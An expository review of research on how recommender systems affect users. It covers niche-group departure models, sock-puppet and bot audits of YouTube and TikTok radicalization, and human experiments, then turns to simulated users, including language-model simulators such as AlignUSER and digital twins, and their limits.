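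Even if she avoids the articles, her opinion may still shift if her friends read them. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), Mollabagher and Naghizadeh replace the user's latest opinion in the average with the opinions of the people around her. If she never clicks but her friends' opinions have all settled at 0.25, the same weights move her opinion to 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.5. In this version, she cuts her chance of clicking whenever her opinion has moved too far. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions are both far enough from her original view, that chance falls to zero. She then stops using the recommendations, although the platform may still count her as a member.

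### How a group disappears

A recommender learns less about people who visit less, so a group it serves badly can become harder to serve. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model this process with two groups, one that wants popular content and one that wants niche content. Users' tastes don't change, and the popular group makes up a fraction *p* of all users. Each group's visit rate, *v*₁ for the popular group and *v*₂ for the niche group, is the chance that a given member visits at a given moment.

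The recommender calculates a score *θ · X* from each visitor's embedding *X*. It shows popular content if the score is positive and niche content if it is negative. A correct guess raises the group's visit rate slightly, and a wrong one lowers it by the same amount. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the chances of a correct guess for each group, the average changes are

d*v*₁/d*t* = *p* *v*₁ (2*c*₁ − 1)

d*v*₂/d*t* = (1 − *p*) *v*₂ (2*c*₂ − 1)

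with both rates kept between 0 and 1. A group therefore grows if the recommender is right about its members more than half the time, and shrinks otherwise.

The recommender learns *θ* from visitors by minimizing its squared error. Shashidhar and colleagues assume that it learns much faster than people change their habits, so at any moment *θ* has the best value for the current mix of visitors:

*θ* = *A*⁻¹ [*p* *v*₁ *μ*₁ − (1 − *p*) *v*₂ *μ*₂]

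Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average embeddings of the two groups, and the matrix *A* adjusts for how widely visitors' embeddings vary. Each group influences *θ* in proportion to its visits. The niche group shrinks when the average score of its members is positive, which happens when

*p* *v*₁ ⟨*μ*₁, *μ*₂⟩ > (1 − *p*) *v*₂ ⟨*μ*₂, *μ*₂⟩

where the brackets stand for a dot product adjusted by *A*⁻¹. The left side is larger when popular users visit more and when the two groups look more alike to the system. The right side is the evidence from the niche group's own visits. As niche users leave, *v*₂ falls and the right side shrinks, so the recommender tends to misjudge the remaining niche users more often.

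For any visit rates, the inequality sets a threshold for *p*. If *p* is above it, the niche group starts to shrink, and it disappears if the threshold does not rise again while the group is shrinking. If ⟨*μ*₁, *μ*₂⟩ is always negative, the groups are easy to tell apart and both stay, whatever their sizes. Shashidhar and colleagues also prove that the two groups can't both disappear. That result depends on good and bad recommendations having equal effects. If a bad recommendation did twice as much harm as a good one did good, a group would need correct guesses two thirds of the time, and two groups that look very similar could both get fewer than that.

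In the main simulation, the "niche" group disappears even though both groups have the same size and the same initial visit rate of 0.5. At the start, *p* is 0.5, which is above the threshold of about 0.46 that the formula gives (the paper gives 0.35). When the popular group makes up only 25% of users, both groups stay.

### A rising average

A platform that surveys its visitors would see this loss as an improvement. The table applies the model's formulas to the main simulation at the start, partway through and at the end, counting each correct guess as a satisfied user.

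| Visit rates (popular, niche) | Popular users satisfied | Niche users satisfied | Average over visits | Average over all original users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 94% | 46% | 70% | 70% |
| 1, 0.25 | 99% | 25% | 84% | 62% |
| 1, almost 0 | 99% | 17% | 99% | 58% |

Satisfaction per visit rises from 70% to 99%, mostly because of the change in who is visiting. If the recommender had not improved at all for popular users, the average would still have risen to 94% once the niche users had gone. Values fall in the last column, which counts both groups equally throughout, including people who have stopped visiting.

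Traffic would not reveal the loss either. Popular users visit twice as often at the end as at the start, which exactly replaces the missing niche visits. Partway through, total visits are 25% higher than at the start. The platform would have to track everyone who was there at the start to see the problem. An audit would also miss it if all the test accounts had typical tastes.

A short trial could also be misleading. In another simulation, both groups' visit rates start at 0.5 and rise at first, because the threshold is 0.53 and *p* is 0.5. By the time the popular group's rate reaches about 0.60 and the niche group's about 0.51, the threshold has dropped to 0.49. The niche group then shrinks until it disappears.

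### Departures from a music service

Shashidhar and colleagues compared the model with logs of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. They classified listeners as niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with niche items, and as popular-heavy if at least 70% were with popular ones. They counted a listener as lost after 30 consecutive days of inactivity. The service lost close to half of the niche-heavy listeners and a quarter of the popular-heavy ones. Listeners who left also tended to click on items further down their lists, which suggests that the ranking suited them less well.

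The difference is large, but the logs do not show that poor recommendations caused it. Someone who plays only a few songs can easily fall into the niche-heavy group by chance, and occasional listeners are more likely to go a month without using the service. Comparing listeners with similar past activity would help separate these explanations.

The researchers also estimated the two groups' sizes and embedding distributions from the logs and ran the model with those values. The niche group disappeared, as the theory predicts for such values. But listeners in the simulation visit less after bad recommendations by assumption, so it cannot confirm that real listeners do. A stronger test would improve recommendations for a random sample of niche listeners and check whether more of them stayed. Such a trial could use a method proposed by Shashidhar and colleagues, who train the recommender to make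 errors at the same rate for both groups. In their simulations, this reduced the bias towards popular content.

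## Test users in audits of YouTube and other recommenders

Outsiders can rarely run experiments on a platform's users, so they often use programs that pose as users, called sock puppets. A sock puppet watches videos according to a rule and records what the platform recommends. The rule is part of the researcher's user model, and it can determine whether an audit finds harm.

Many of these audits concern political videos on YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube's recommendations kept leading viewers to more extreme versions of whatever they had watched. Researchers have since tested this claim with automated test users, browsing records and experiments on people. Their findings differ, partly because they make different assumptions about how viewers choose videos.

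### Puppets that follow every recommendation

An early audit, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), collected more than two million recommendations to find out which channels a viewer could reach from others. Viewers could reach "alt-right" videos, the most extreme group in the study, only through recommended channels, not recommended videos. The audit did not cover personalized recommendations, which depend on an account's watch history.

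In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 puppets by giving each a viewing history. Each puppet belonged to one of five groups, from very left to very right, and watched 100 videos of that leaning for 30 seconds each. The researchers scored a video's slant from −1 (left) to +1 (right) based on which partisan figures the people who shared it followed on Twitter. After training, each puppet recorded its home page, then started from a training video and accepted about 20 successive "up next" recommendations.

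After training, the top video on the home page was very right for 65.5% of the very-right puppets and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. Along the trail, the slant of like-minded videos barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. But the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell somewhat. About 36% of all puppets, and 40% of the very-right ones, received at least one such recommendation.

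These figures describe a viewer who follows every recommendation. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2% chance of leading to a problematic channel, 33% of such viewers will reach one (1 − 0.98²⁰). Someone who follows only four of the 20, and otherwise picks ordinary videos, has an 8% chance. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click.

Other details of a puppet's design can also affect an audit's results. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* compared real users' recommendations with those collected through YouTube's programming interface and through browsers with no history. Real users who searched for anti-vaccine content got more pro-vaccine videos and fewer irrelevant ones than the automated methods did.

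Audits disagree about the direction of YouTube's political bias. Haroon and colleagues found signs that the platform favours the right, while *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, found that it favours the left. The two teams gave their bots different histories and classified videos differently, and either choice could have contributed to the disagreement.

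Having test users follow recommendations is less artificial on TikTok, where the "For You" feed plays one video after another. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 week-long runs with bots. Most of the bots first watched up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then up to 1,200 from the feed. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content matching their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats. The researchers could not determine whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused the gap. Real viewers also influence the feed by swiping past videos they don't like.

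### What browsing records show

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) used the browsing histories of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found little evidence that YouTube drives people to more radical political content. People who watched far-right videos on YouTube also consumed far-right content elsewhere online. They often reached the videos from other websites, and long viewing sessions did not lead them to more far-right videos.

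According to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, six of seven studies of pathways to extremist content implicated the recommender. One of the seven used a browser plug-in to record what participants watched and what YouTube recommended, and found that 9.2% of participants watched a video from an extremist channel.

Browsing records show what people clicked, but not what else YouTube offered or what they would have watched without its recommendations. Counting clicks on recommendations can also overstate their effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat that she might have searched for anyway. Click counts can also understate the effect, because they leave out views that come from a subscription, even if a recommendation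 introduced the viewer to that channel months earlier.

### The amplification paradox

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation of how YouTube's recommendations could favour extreme content without driving its consumption. The explanation is based on an agent-based model, a simulation in which each user follows simple rules.

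The model has 600 users, arranged from left to right by their politics, and 600 items: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. Each item has a fixed utility for each user. Centre items appeal to users across most of the range, while far-right items have almost no utility except to users near the right end. The recommender is a collaborative filter that compares each user with the ten most similar others, giving more weight to closer matches, and offers 20 items new to the user.

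The researchers first let every user interact with the system, about 60 times on average, choosing items with probability proportional to utility. They then picked users at random, replaced each one's record with a single item, and let them start again. These users chose at random from the list in one simulation, as a puppet might, and still chose by utility in the other.

The paper's utility curves show how much this matters. Suppose the list contains four far-right items and 16 centre ones. A random chooser picks a far-right item 20% of the time, whatever their politics. If users choose by utility, someone exactly in the middle of the range picks one less than 0.01% of the time, and someone nine tenths of the way to the right picks one about 39% of the time.

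Random choosers saw more and more far-left and far-right content, wherever they started. For those who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step to 17% at the twentieth. Users who started in the centre and chose by utility were rarely offered extreme items and rarely chose them. No group of users who chose by utility consumed more extreme content than its "relative utility", the share it would consume if it chose from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore say that the recommender "deamplifies" extreme content, even though random choosers see more of it.

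The likely reason is that each choice affects which users the filter treats as similar. If a centrist ignores far-right items, her record still looks like a centrist's, so the filter keeps comparing her with other centrists. A random chooser who picks a far-right item starts to resemble that item's fans, who have consumed many similar items. The paper does not test this step separately. The model does not depend on the items being political, and the researchers expect the same pattern for harmless niche subjects such as Japanese carpentry.

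They call the result "analogous to an 'existence proof'" because they tried only one set of parameters. It shows that the audits and the browsing records can both be right, but not that this happens on YouTube. The rise for blind followers is also modest, because far-right items already make up 12.5% of the catalogue.

The benchmark for amplification, which is consumption in proportion to utility, also favors the recommender. People would have to know all 600 items to meet it, and on a real platform few would find a niche video without help. A recommender could introduce someone to far-right videos she would never have found, and the model would still count them as deamplified if she watched them less than in proportion to their utility to her. The model also holds tastes fixed, so watching an extreme video by chance doesn't make a centrist more likely to want another.

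### Bots that copy a person first

A puppet trained on one kind of content may resemble nobody. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, started from real histories instead. Four bots each watch the first 60 videos in one person's history, which gives YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then watches the person's next 60 videos. The other three, the counterfactual bots, follow these rules:

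- take the top video in the sidebar ("up next")
- take a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
- take a random video from the top 15 on the home page

The researchers subtract the partisanship of a rule-following bot's videos from that of the copying bot's videos. They interpret the difference as the person's preference for partisan content beyond what YouTube recommends.

The histories came from a panel that recorded 87,988 Americans' desktop browsing in 2021 and 2022. Of the 125 histories in the main experiment, 32 were centrist and 93 came from a far-right cluster that made up about 1% of histories. The researchers oversampled this cluster to get enough heavy viewers.

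For centrists, the copying bot and the rule-following bots differed little. For far-right viewers, the copying bot watched more partisan videos than the rule-following bots, and the gap was larger for people with more far-right videos in their history. In a regression, the baseline gap was 0.016 for random sidebar videos, 0.029 for "up next" and 0.047 for the home page, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Every ten extra far-right videos in the shared history added 0.02 to 0.03 to the gap.

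A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing changes. Each bot copied one of 44 far-right users' viewing histories, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 videos from the centrist's history, whether the bot had first watched 30 or 120 from the far-right one. The home page changed more slowly, especially after a long far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 steps.

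These findings are compatible with those of Haroon and colleagues, who compared the end of a trail with its beginning, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared a trail with what a real person watched. A trail can include more conspiracy videos as it goes on and still be milder than the viewing of someone who seeks them out.

However, calling the difference "preference" overstates what the method measures. Suppose three of the 30 sidebar videos are far right. The random bot will pick a far-right video 10% of the time, but a person who wants such videos may pick one every time. The method would attribute the entire difference to her preference, even though the sidebar supplied every video and she might not have found them otherwise. The copied histories also came from people who were seeing YouTube's recommendations. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations are milder than what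 heavy far-right viewers watch, but it cannot show what these people would watch if YouTube had no recommender.

Another limitation is that the bots did several months' worth of viewing in two or three days. The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce views of borderline content and harmful misinformation.

### People on an imitation of YouTube

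In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues used people instead of bots, which let them measure attitudes as well as viewing. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with videos and recommendations collected from YouTube, and recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments.

In the first three experiments, participants saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. The researchers randomly assigned participants to balanced or slanted lists. A balanced list had two videos on the same side as the one just watched and two on the other side, while a slanted list had three on the same side and one on the other. In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed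 equally extreme or became more extreme.

Slanted lists raised the share of like-minded videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, but attitudes hardly moved. The only significant effects of slanted lists on policy attitudes were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. Increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect compared with constant ones, although moderates shifted modestly depending on which side's videos they saw.

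The weak effect on attitudes is less surprising given how little the lists changed what people watched. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to about a quarter to a half of one video. The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment but did not let people choose their videos. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations were not based on anyone's personal history. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small, susceptible group.

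### Why unrealistic users are useful

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2020), Yao, Halpern and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, defend testing with programs that always take the top video, though the studies above may make such programs look like a poor test. They argue that even if only a few people are prone to skip meals for dessert, it is worth knowing whether a food recommender would encourage them to do so.

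Other researchers try to make simulated users more lifelike, some with language models, but Yao and colleagues keep theirs simple on purpose. They argue that simulating a user realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and that simple rules make it easier to tell what caused a result.

| Test user | Behaviour | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Always takes the top item | Where the system's first choices lead |
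| Uniform | Picks at random from the list | Changes that no user preference caused |
| Ranked | Picks higher items more often | The same, for someone who favours the top of the list |
| Attribute-preferring | Tends to pick, or avoid, items with a certain attribute | The system's response to choices |
| Attribute-rating | Picks at random, but rates items up or down by an attribute | The system's response to ratings |

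These users let the team study popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular. The system updated its profile of each user after every choice but did not retrain its underlying model, so the results leave out the effects of retraining that Chaney and colleagues simulated.

The first test used a matrix factorization model trained on about a million film ratings from MovieLens. Each simulated user started with a real person's history and made 150 choices. When users chose at random and rated everything positively, the first recommendations were much more popular than the films in their histories. Later recommendations became less popular in almost every run. A test that stopped after one step would have shown only the initial bias toward popular films.

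The catalogue might explain the decline. The system never recommended a film twice, and with only 3,952 films it would gradually use up the popular ones, a constraint Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Tastes cannot explain the decline, because these users had none. When Yao and colleagues gave users preferences, ratings affected popularity more than choices did. Popularity still fell for users who favoured popular films in their choices.

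The second test used a large production recommender, a neural network that selects from millions of items. Each user began with one random item. The table shows the results for users who chose at random. It gives popularity as a percentile, so an item at 90 is more popular than 90% of items.

| Average popularity of starting item | Average change at first step | Average popularity at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
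| 13.8 | +66.1 | 81.9 |
| 37.1 | +45.9 | 82.4 |
| 62.5 | +20.1 | 82.9 |
| 88.4 | −1.5 | 84.0 |

The system moved users from any starting item to about the 80th percentile of popularity or above in one step, and on average they stayed there. This is not necessarily a harm, since popular items may be a reasonable guess for a new user. But users who avoided popular items reached only items of middling popularity, and their recommendations still depended heavily on their starting item after 20 steps. A new user with niche tastes might leave before the system learned them, as in the model by Shashidhar and colleagues.

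The trend also varied widely between runs. For random choosers, popularity fell on average by 0.028 percentile points per step, or 1.4 points over 50 steps. But it rose in 41% of the runs, and in the top 5% it rose by at least 0.44 points per step, or 22 points over 50 steps. These users all followed the same rule, so the differences came from their starting items and chance.

### Possible users and actual users

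A test user shows how a system would treat someone who behaved the same way, even if no real person does. A panel of real people shows what happened to actual users, but not how the system would treat behaviour that no one in the panel showed. To estimate total harm, a researcher needs to know how badly the system treats each kind of user, which Haroon's audit gives evidence about, and how many users of that kind there are, which browsing records give evidence about.

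Recommendations can seriously harm a small share of viewers even when their average effect is near zero. Suppose slanted recommendations move 1% of viewers by half the length of Liu's attitude scale and leave everyone else unchanged. The average then moves by 0.005. Liu's first three experiments could reliably detect effects only of about 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably miss this one. But 1% of YouTube's active users in the United States, who number over 250 million, is at least 2.5 million people. An experiment needs about 16 times as many participants to detect an average effect a quarter as large, and Liu and colleagues already had difficulty recruiting enough.

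Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied heavy viewers separately, which helps only if those viewers are the vulnerable ones. The people most at risk from a recommender may not yet have watched anything extreme, and their records look like everyone else's. A comparison that starts with people whose viewing is already far right would miss any effect on them.

A platform could use test users to find the simulated behaviour that leads to the worst recommendations, then search its logs for real people who behave the same way. It could give some of them, chosen at random, safer recommendations and compare how they fare with the rest. Outsiders would struggle to do this because the people they need are rare. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found only 90 people with histories of heavy far-right viewing in their panel of 87,988.

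## Simulated users with richer behaviour

Yao and colleagues kept their test users simple so they could tell what caused each result. To forecast how a recommender will affect a population, researchers need simulated users who choose roughly as that population does. Researchers have tried fitting a separate choice model to each person and, since 2023, using language models to simulate users. Both methods add detail, which can make simulated users more believable without making the forecast more accurate.

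### One choice model for everyone

Most simulations give every user the same choice model, which can hide a harm completely. Suppose one person in ten always takes the top recommendation and the others never do. A simulation in which every user takes it with probability 0.1 matches the average rate, but the chance that a given simulated user follows ten recommendations in a row is one in ten billion, compared with 10% in the real population.

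*From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) compared common choice models with real viewing. The researchers took 2,461 MovieLens users who rated films in each year from 2008 to 2010, trained recommenders on the first year and simulated the next 24 months. Each month the recommender offered ten films, the simulated user picked some, and the recommender retrained. The researchers combined five recommenders with 14 choice models. Some models picked the two top-ranked films, two random films or the two most popular. Others gave each film a chance of being picked that fell with its rank, at a rate that differed between models.

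They scored each model in two ways. One score was the share of months in which the simulated user picked at least one film that the real person rated that month. The other was how closely the genres in the simulated history matched those in the real one at the end, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows three of the models with ItemKNN, the item-based filter. The second column is calculated from the models' formulas, assuming the user decides on each film independently.

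| Choice model | Films picked per month | Months with an exact match | Genre similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance falls steeply with rank | 0.3 | 1.6% | 0.871 |
| Top two | 2 | 2.5% | 0.852 |
| Chance falls slowly with rank | 3.4 | 3.4% | 0.842 |

The steep model has the best genre score of all 14 models and the fewest exact matches, while the slow model has the worst genre score and the most exact matches. The number of picks probably explains both results. Real users rated about two films a month, while the steep model picks one every three months. Its simulated history therefore still consists mostly of the person's real ratings from before the simulation, so its genres stay close to the real ones. The slow model makes more picks, so it has more chances to match a real choice by luck. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of picks affects their measures, which means that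 a simulated user can score well on realism while picking very few films.

The steep model was also the best fit for more people than any other model, but for only 25.8% of them. The researchers therefore built a "mosaic" that gave each person the model that fitted them best with ItemKNN, and tested it with the other four recommenders. Genre similarity rose by 0.002 to 0.005 with three of them, but not with the fourth, which recommends at random. Even these small gains overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose each person's model using the same two years of real ratings on which they then scored it.

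The study found that the most realistic choice model depends on the person and on the measure. It did not test whether making simulated users differ from one another would change a finding about harm, such as a growing bias towards popular films.

### Tastes four years later

A model fitted to one person may also go out of date. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, tested this on music listeners, expecting trouble with children because their tastes change quickly. They used records of 1,262 people aged 12 to 25 in October 2011 and followed which new artists each person started listening to over five years. They trained the recommender on the first six months of data, fitted the choice model on the next six, and tested it on the remaining four years.

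The choice model came from research on human memory. It scores each genre by adding up *t*^(−*d*) over all the times the person has listened to it, where *t* is the number of hours since each occasion. A small *d* favours genres the person has played often, and a large *d* favours those played recently. For example, a genre played ten times 100 hours ago scores 2.5 at *d* = 0.3 and 0.25 at *d* = 0.8. A genre played once an hour ago scores 1 at either value, so it ranks higher only at *d* = 0.8. The researchers tried six values of *d* and used the one that best matched each person's listening.

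With ItemKNN, fitting a value to each user gave an average similarity to real listening of 0.604 during the fitting period, slightly below the 0.610 reached with a single value for everybody. The average over all six values was also 0.604, so assigning them at random might have done about as well. Each value had only one run per user, so some users' "best" value may have scored highest by chance. However, the individually fitted model lost accuracy more slowly during those six months.

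The match got much worse over the longer test. The table covers listeners who were 13 at the start, using EASEr, a recommender that learns which artists tend to share listeners. Similarity is calculated only from artists taken up in the same four weeks, so earlier listening cannot inflate it.

| Four-week period | Start of simulation | One year later | At about 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "alternative" artists, simulated | 21.1% | 23.8% | 21.6% |
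| Share of "alternative" artists, real | 17.1% | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| New artists, simulated | 18.7 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| New artists, real | 13.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Genre similarity | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.497 |

The simulated teenagers kept their old enthusiasm while the real ones lost it. Only 42 people in the data were 13, but similarity fell at every age. It fell about as much for young adults as for children, so a warning meant for simulations of children applies more widely. The fall was steepest in the first two years, which is as long as the shopping and music simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues ran. The simulation leaves out friends, fashions and music that people found without a recommender, which may explain some of the mismatch.

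### A language model as the user

A language model can simulate a user if a program describes the situation in words and carries out the actions the model outputs. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi et al., 2026) describes a typical setup. The program gives the model a profile with an age, an occupation, personality scores, and habits estimated from a real person's ratings. Someone whose average rating is below 3.5 out of 5, for instance, counts as extremely picky. The model also has a memory that lists films the person liked or disliked.

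The program then shows a page of four recommended films with short summaries. The model works out which ones its character would watch and chooses an action, such as opening a film's description, turning the page or leaving. The program updates the memory, shows the next page and repeats the process until the model chooses to leave. The program can then prompt the model to rate its character's satisfaction from 1 to 10.

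RecAgent (2023) was an early system of this type, and *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) treats it as a key example of the move from predicting single labels to generating sequences of behaviour. Like most early systems, RecAgent relied on instructions to a general-purpose language model. Such a model has learned a lot about how people describe their choices, but it has had little training in reproducing what particular people did on a particular website.

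### Learning from recorded shoppers

In AlignUSER, Bougie and colleagues at Woven by Toyota add that practice by training Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on two tasks.

The first task is to predict the next page from the current page and an action. The model learns, for example, that clicking on a product leads to its details and that an empty search returns nothing. Some training sequences come from random exploration, so they include pages that few people visit.

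The other task uses counterfactual actions, which are things the person could have done but didn't. Suppose a shopper looking at a page of kettles opened the reviews of the second one. The model proposes three other actions it finds plausible, such as buying the first kettle, turning the page or leaving. The program works out where each would have led. The model then writes an explanation of why the shopper's real choice was better and suited the profile, and it learns to produce that explanation followed by the real action. Training minimizes

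*L* = *L*(next page) + 0.5 *L*(explanation and action)

where each *L* is smaller when the model gives the correct text a higher probability.

This method requires the model to explain the shopper's click as the better choice, even if the shopper clicked by accident or regretted it a minute later. When AlignUSER later acts as a user, it is instructed to consider what a careful person would do, taking future consequences into account. Both steps assume that people choose deliberately, which makes the method awkward for studying people like Kleinberg's users, who keep watching on impulse after they have stopped benefiting.

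### Matching single choices

Researchers can check simulated users against individual people's choices, population totals, or the effect of a change that does not appear in the data. Passing one check does not guarantee passing another.

AlignUSER is a clear advance in predicting single choices. Given a page from a real shopping session, it predicted the person's exact next action 51.5% of the time, or 52.9% with extra memory and reasoning steps. This is a strict standard, since a predicted search must match the shopper's exact words. RecAgent scored 22.7%, and AlignUSER without counterfactual training scored 37.3%. The comparison with RecAgent favours AlignUSER because AlignUSER had trained on other sessions from the same dataset. The paper also reports no score for the same model trained only to copy the recorded actions, so it is unclear how much the explanations contribute.

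Even at 51.5% accuracy per action, the chance of getting five actions in a row right is only about 4% if the errors are independent. In a full simulation, a wrong action also leads to a page the real person never saw.

Bougie and colleagues had GPT-4o, another language model, score how human each system's behaviour looked. On the shopping data, RecAgent scored 3.05 out of 5, a later system called SimUSER scored 4.05 and AlignUSER scored 4.31. But SimUSER correctly predicted only 24.2% of actions, barely more than RecAgent, so a high score for looking human is poor evidence that a system chooses as people do.

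People's behaviour seems to be harder to predict without detailed click records. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that each imitate one person using that person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, compared with 73.4% for a model with no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.15 achieved with demographic information alone.

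Memorized data can inflate simulators' scores on such tests. The MovieLens ratings have been public for years, and a language model may have memorized information about the films or even the ratings themselves. Bougie and colleagues checked for this by removing every film whose genre the model could name. Errors then rose for all the simulators they compared, though AlignUSER held up best. Because the check only covers knowledge about films, it cannot show whether the model has memorized particular ratings.

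### Matching a population

A simulation can be wrong about individuals and still get aggregate figures right if its errors cancel out. AlignUSER does well on some of these figures. Its simulated shoppers visited 5.1 pages per session, compared with 5.3 for real people and 3.5 for RecAgent. Its purchase rate was 2.5 percentage points from the real one, while RecAgent's was 16.3 points away. It also came close to the real distribution of film ratings.

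Variation between people is harder to reproduce. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. A simulation with too little variation can miss rare harms. Suppose a feed harms only people whose susceptibility is more than two standard deviations above average, which is about 2.3% of a normally distributed population. If simulated users have the same average susceptibility but only 70% of the standard deviation, about 0.2% of them pass that threshold, and the simulation misses about nine tenths of the people harmed.

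Simulated users can exaggerate differences between groups even when they understate differences between individuals. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simulated samples flattened or caricatured groups. The digital twins behaved more like models given only demographic information than like the people they were supposed to imitate. Longer profiles do not necessarily help, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports evidence that bias grows as researchers add personal details written by a language model.

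Simulated users can also be too agreeable. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), they tend to accept most film suggestions whatever their stated tastes, while real people reject nearly half. A simulation with such users could easily miss the user departures that Shashidhar and colleagues studied, because few simulated users would find a recommendation bad enough to make them leave. Balog and Zhai's *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2024) describes a study in which language-model users tended to mention popular items. If they also choose popular items, sales in the simulation will look concentrated whatever the recommender does.

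An average can hide these problems. Designers often give simulated users an activity trait that should control only how long they browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that this trait also affects which items the users like, and that the error carries over into satisfaction scores. A platform might then prefer one recommender to another because of how the language model simulating the users interprets the word "active".

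### Predicting the effect of a change

A simulator can give realistic responses and still misestimate how much they change. Suppose people's average support for a policy is 60 out of 100, and reading a certain message raises it to 62. A simulator that predicts 61 in both cases is off by only one point each time but shows no effect. One that predicts 50 and 52 is off by ten points each time but gets the two-point effect right.

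Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that language models can imitate people's responses realistically and still misjudge how interventions change them. They had three models imitate 59,508 people in 62 countries, using data from a trial of 11 interventions meant to influence climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' responses were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, close to the 23.0 to 23.7 points of ordinary regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. Across countries, the correlation between how realistic the responses were and how accurate the effect estimates were was just 0.10.

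Trying to make simulated responses more realistic could make estimates of effects worse. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of similar people's answers, the responses became more accurate, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The link between belief and action was also too strong in the simulated data, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.75 for one model, compared with 0.11 among people. The experiment used small, older models and did not involve recommenders, so the size of the error may differ in other settings. Overstating this link would still be a serious error when simulating users of a feed, since people often keep watching things they say they want less of.

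Other evidence is more encouraging. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes work in which digital twins reproduced the average effects of human experiments but revealed little about which individuals differed. In the closest test for recommenders, Bougie and colleagues simulated 55 past A/B tests from a food platform, each of which had randomly split users between two or more versions of a system. The number of pages visited in AlignUSER's simulations correlated better with the real figures than the numbers from earlier simulators did.

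The paper does not make clear what the correlation compares, so it is hard to tell how much this result shows. If the correlation pools all the versions, a simulator could score well just by predicting which pages get more use. Suppose each of the 55 tests has two versions, and the differences between tests are larger than those within them. A simulator that ranked the tests correctly but predicted the wrong winner in every one would still have a rank correlation above 0.99. The share of tests in which it predicted the right winner would be more informative, though it would still measure how well the simulator predicts engagement, not utility.

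Success on well-known experiments may also reflect memorised results. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly favoured a preselected option, as people often do, in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. The twins were also more likely than people to choose content strategically to influence later recommendations. A simulation built on them could therefore exaggerate the strategic behaviour that Cen and colleagues measured.

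### When human data can correct the simulation

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when simulated responses can reveal a human effect. All three work at Spotify. Their method first uses an experiment on people to learn a calibration function μ(*X*, *Y**), the average human response for someone with characteristics *X* and simulated response *Y**. The estimated effect is then

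E[μ(*X*, *Y**) | new version] − E[μ(*X*, *Y**) | old version]

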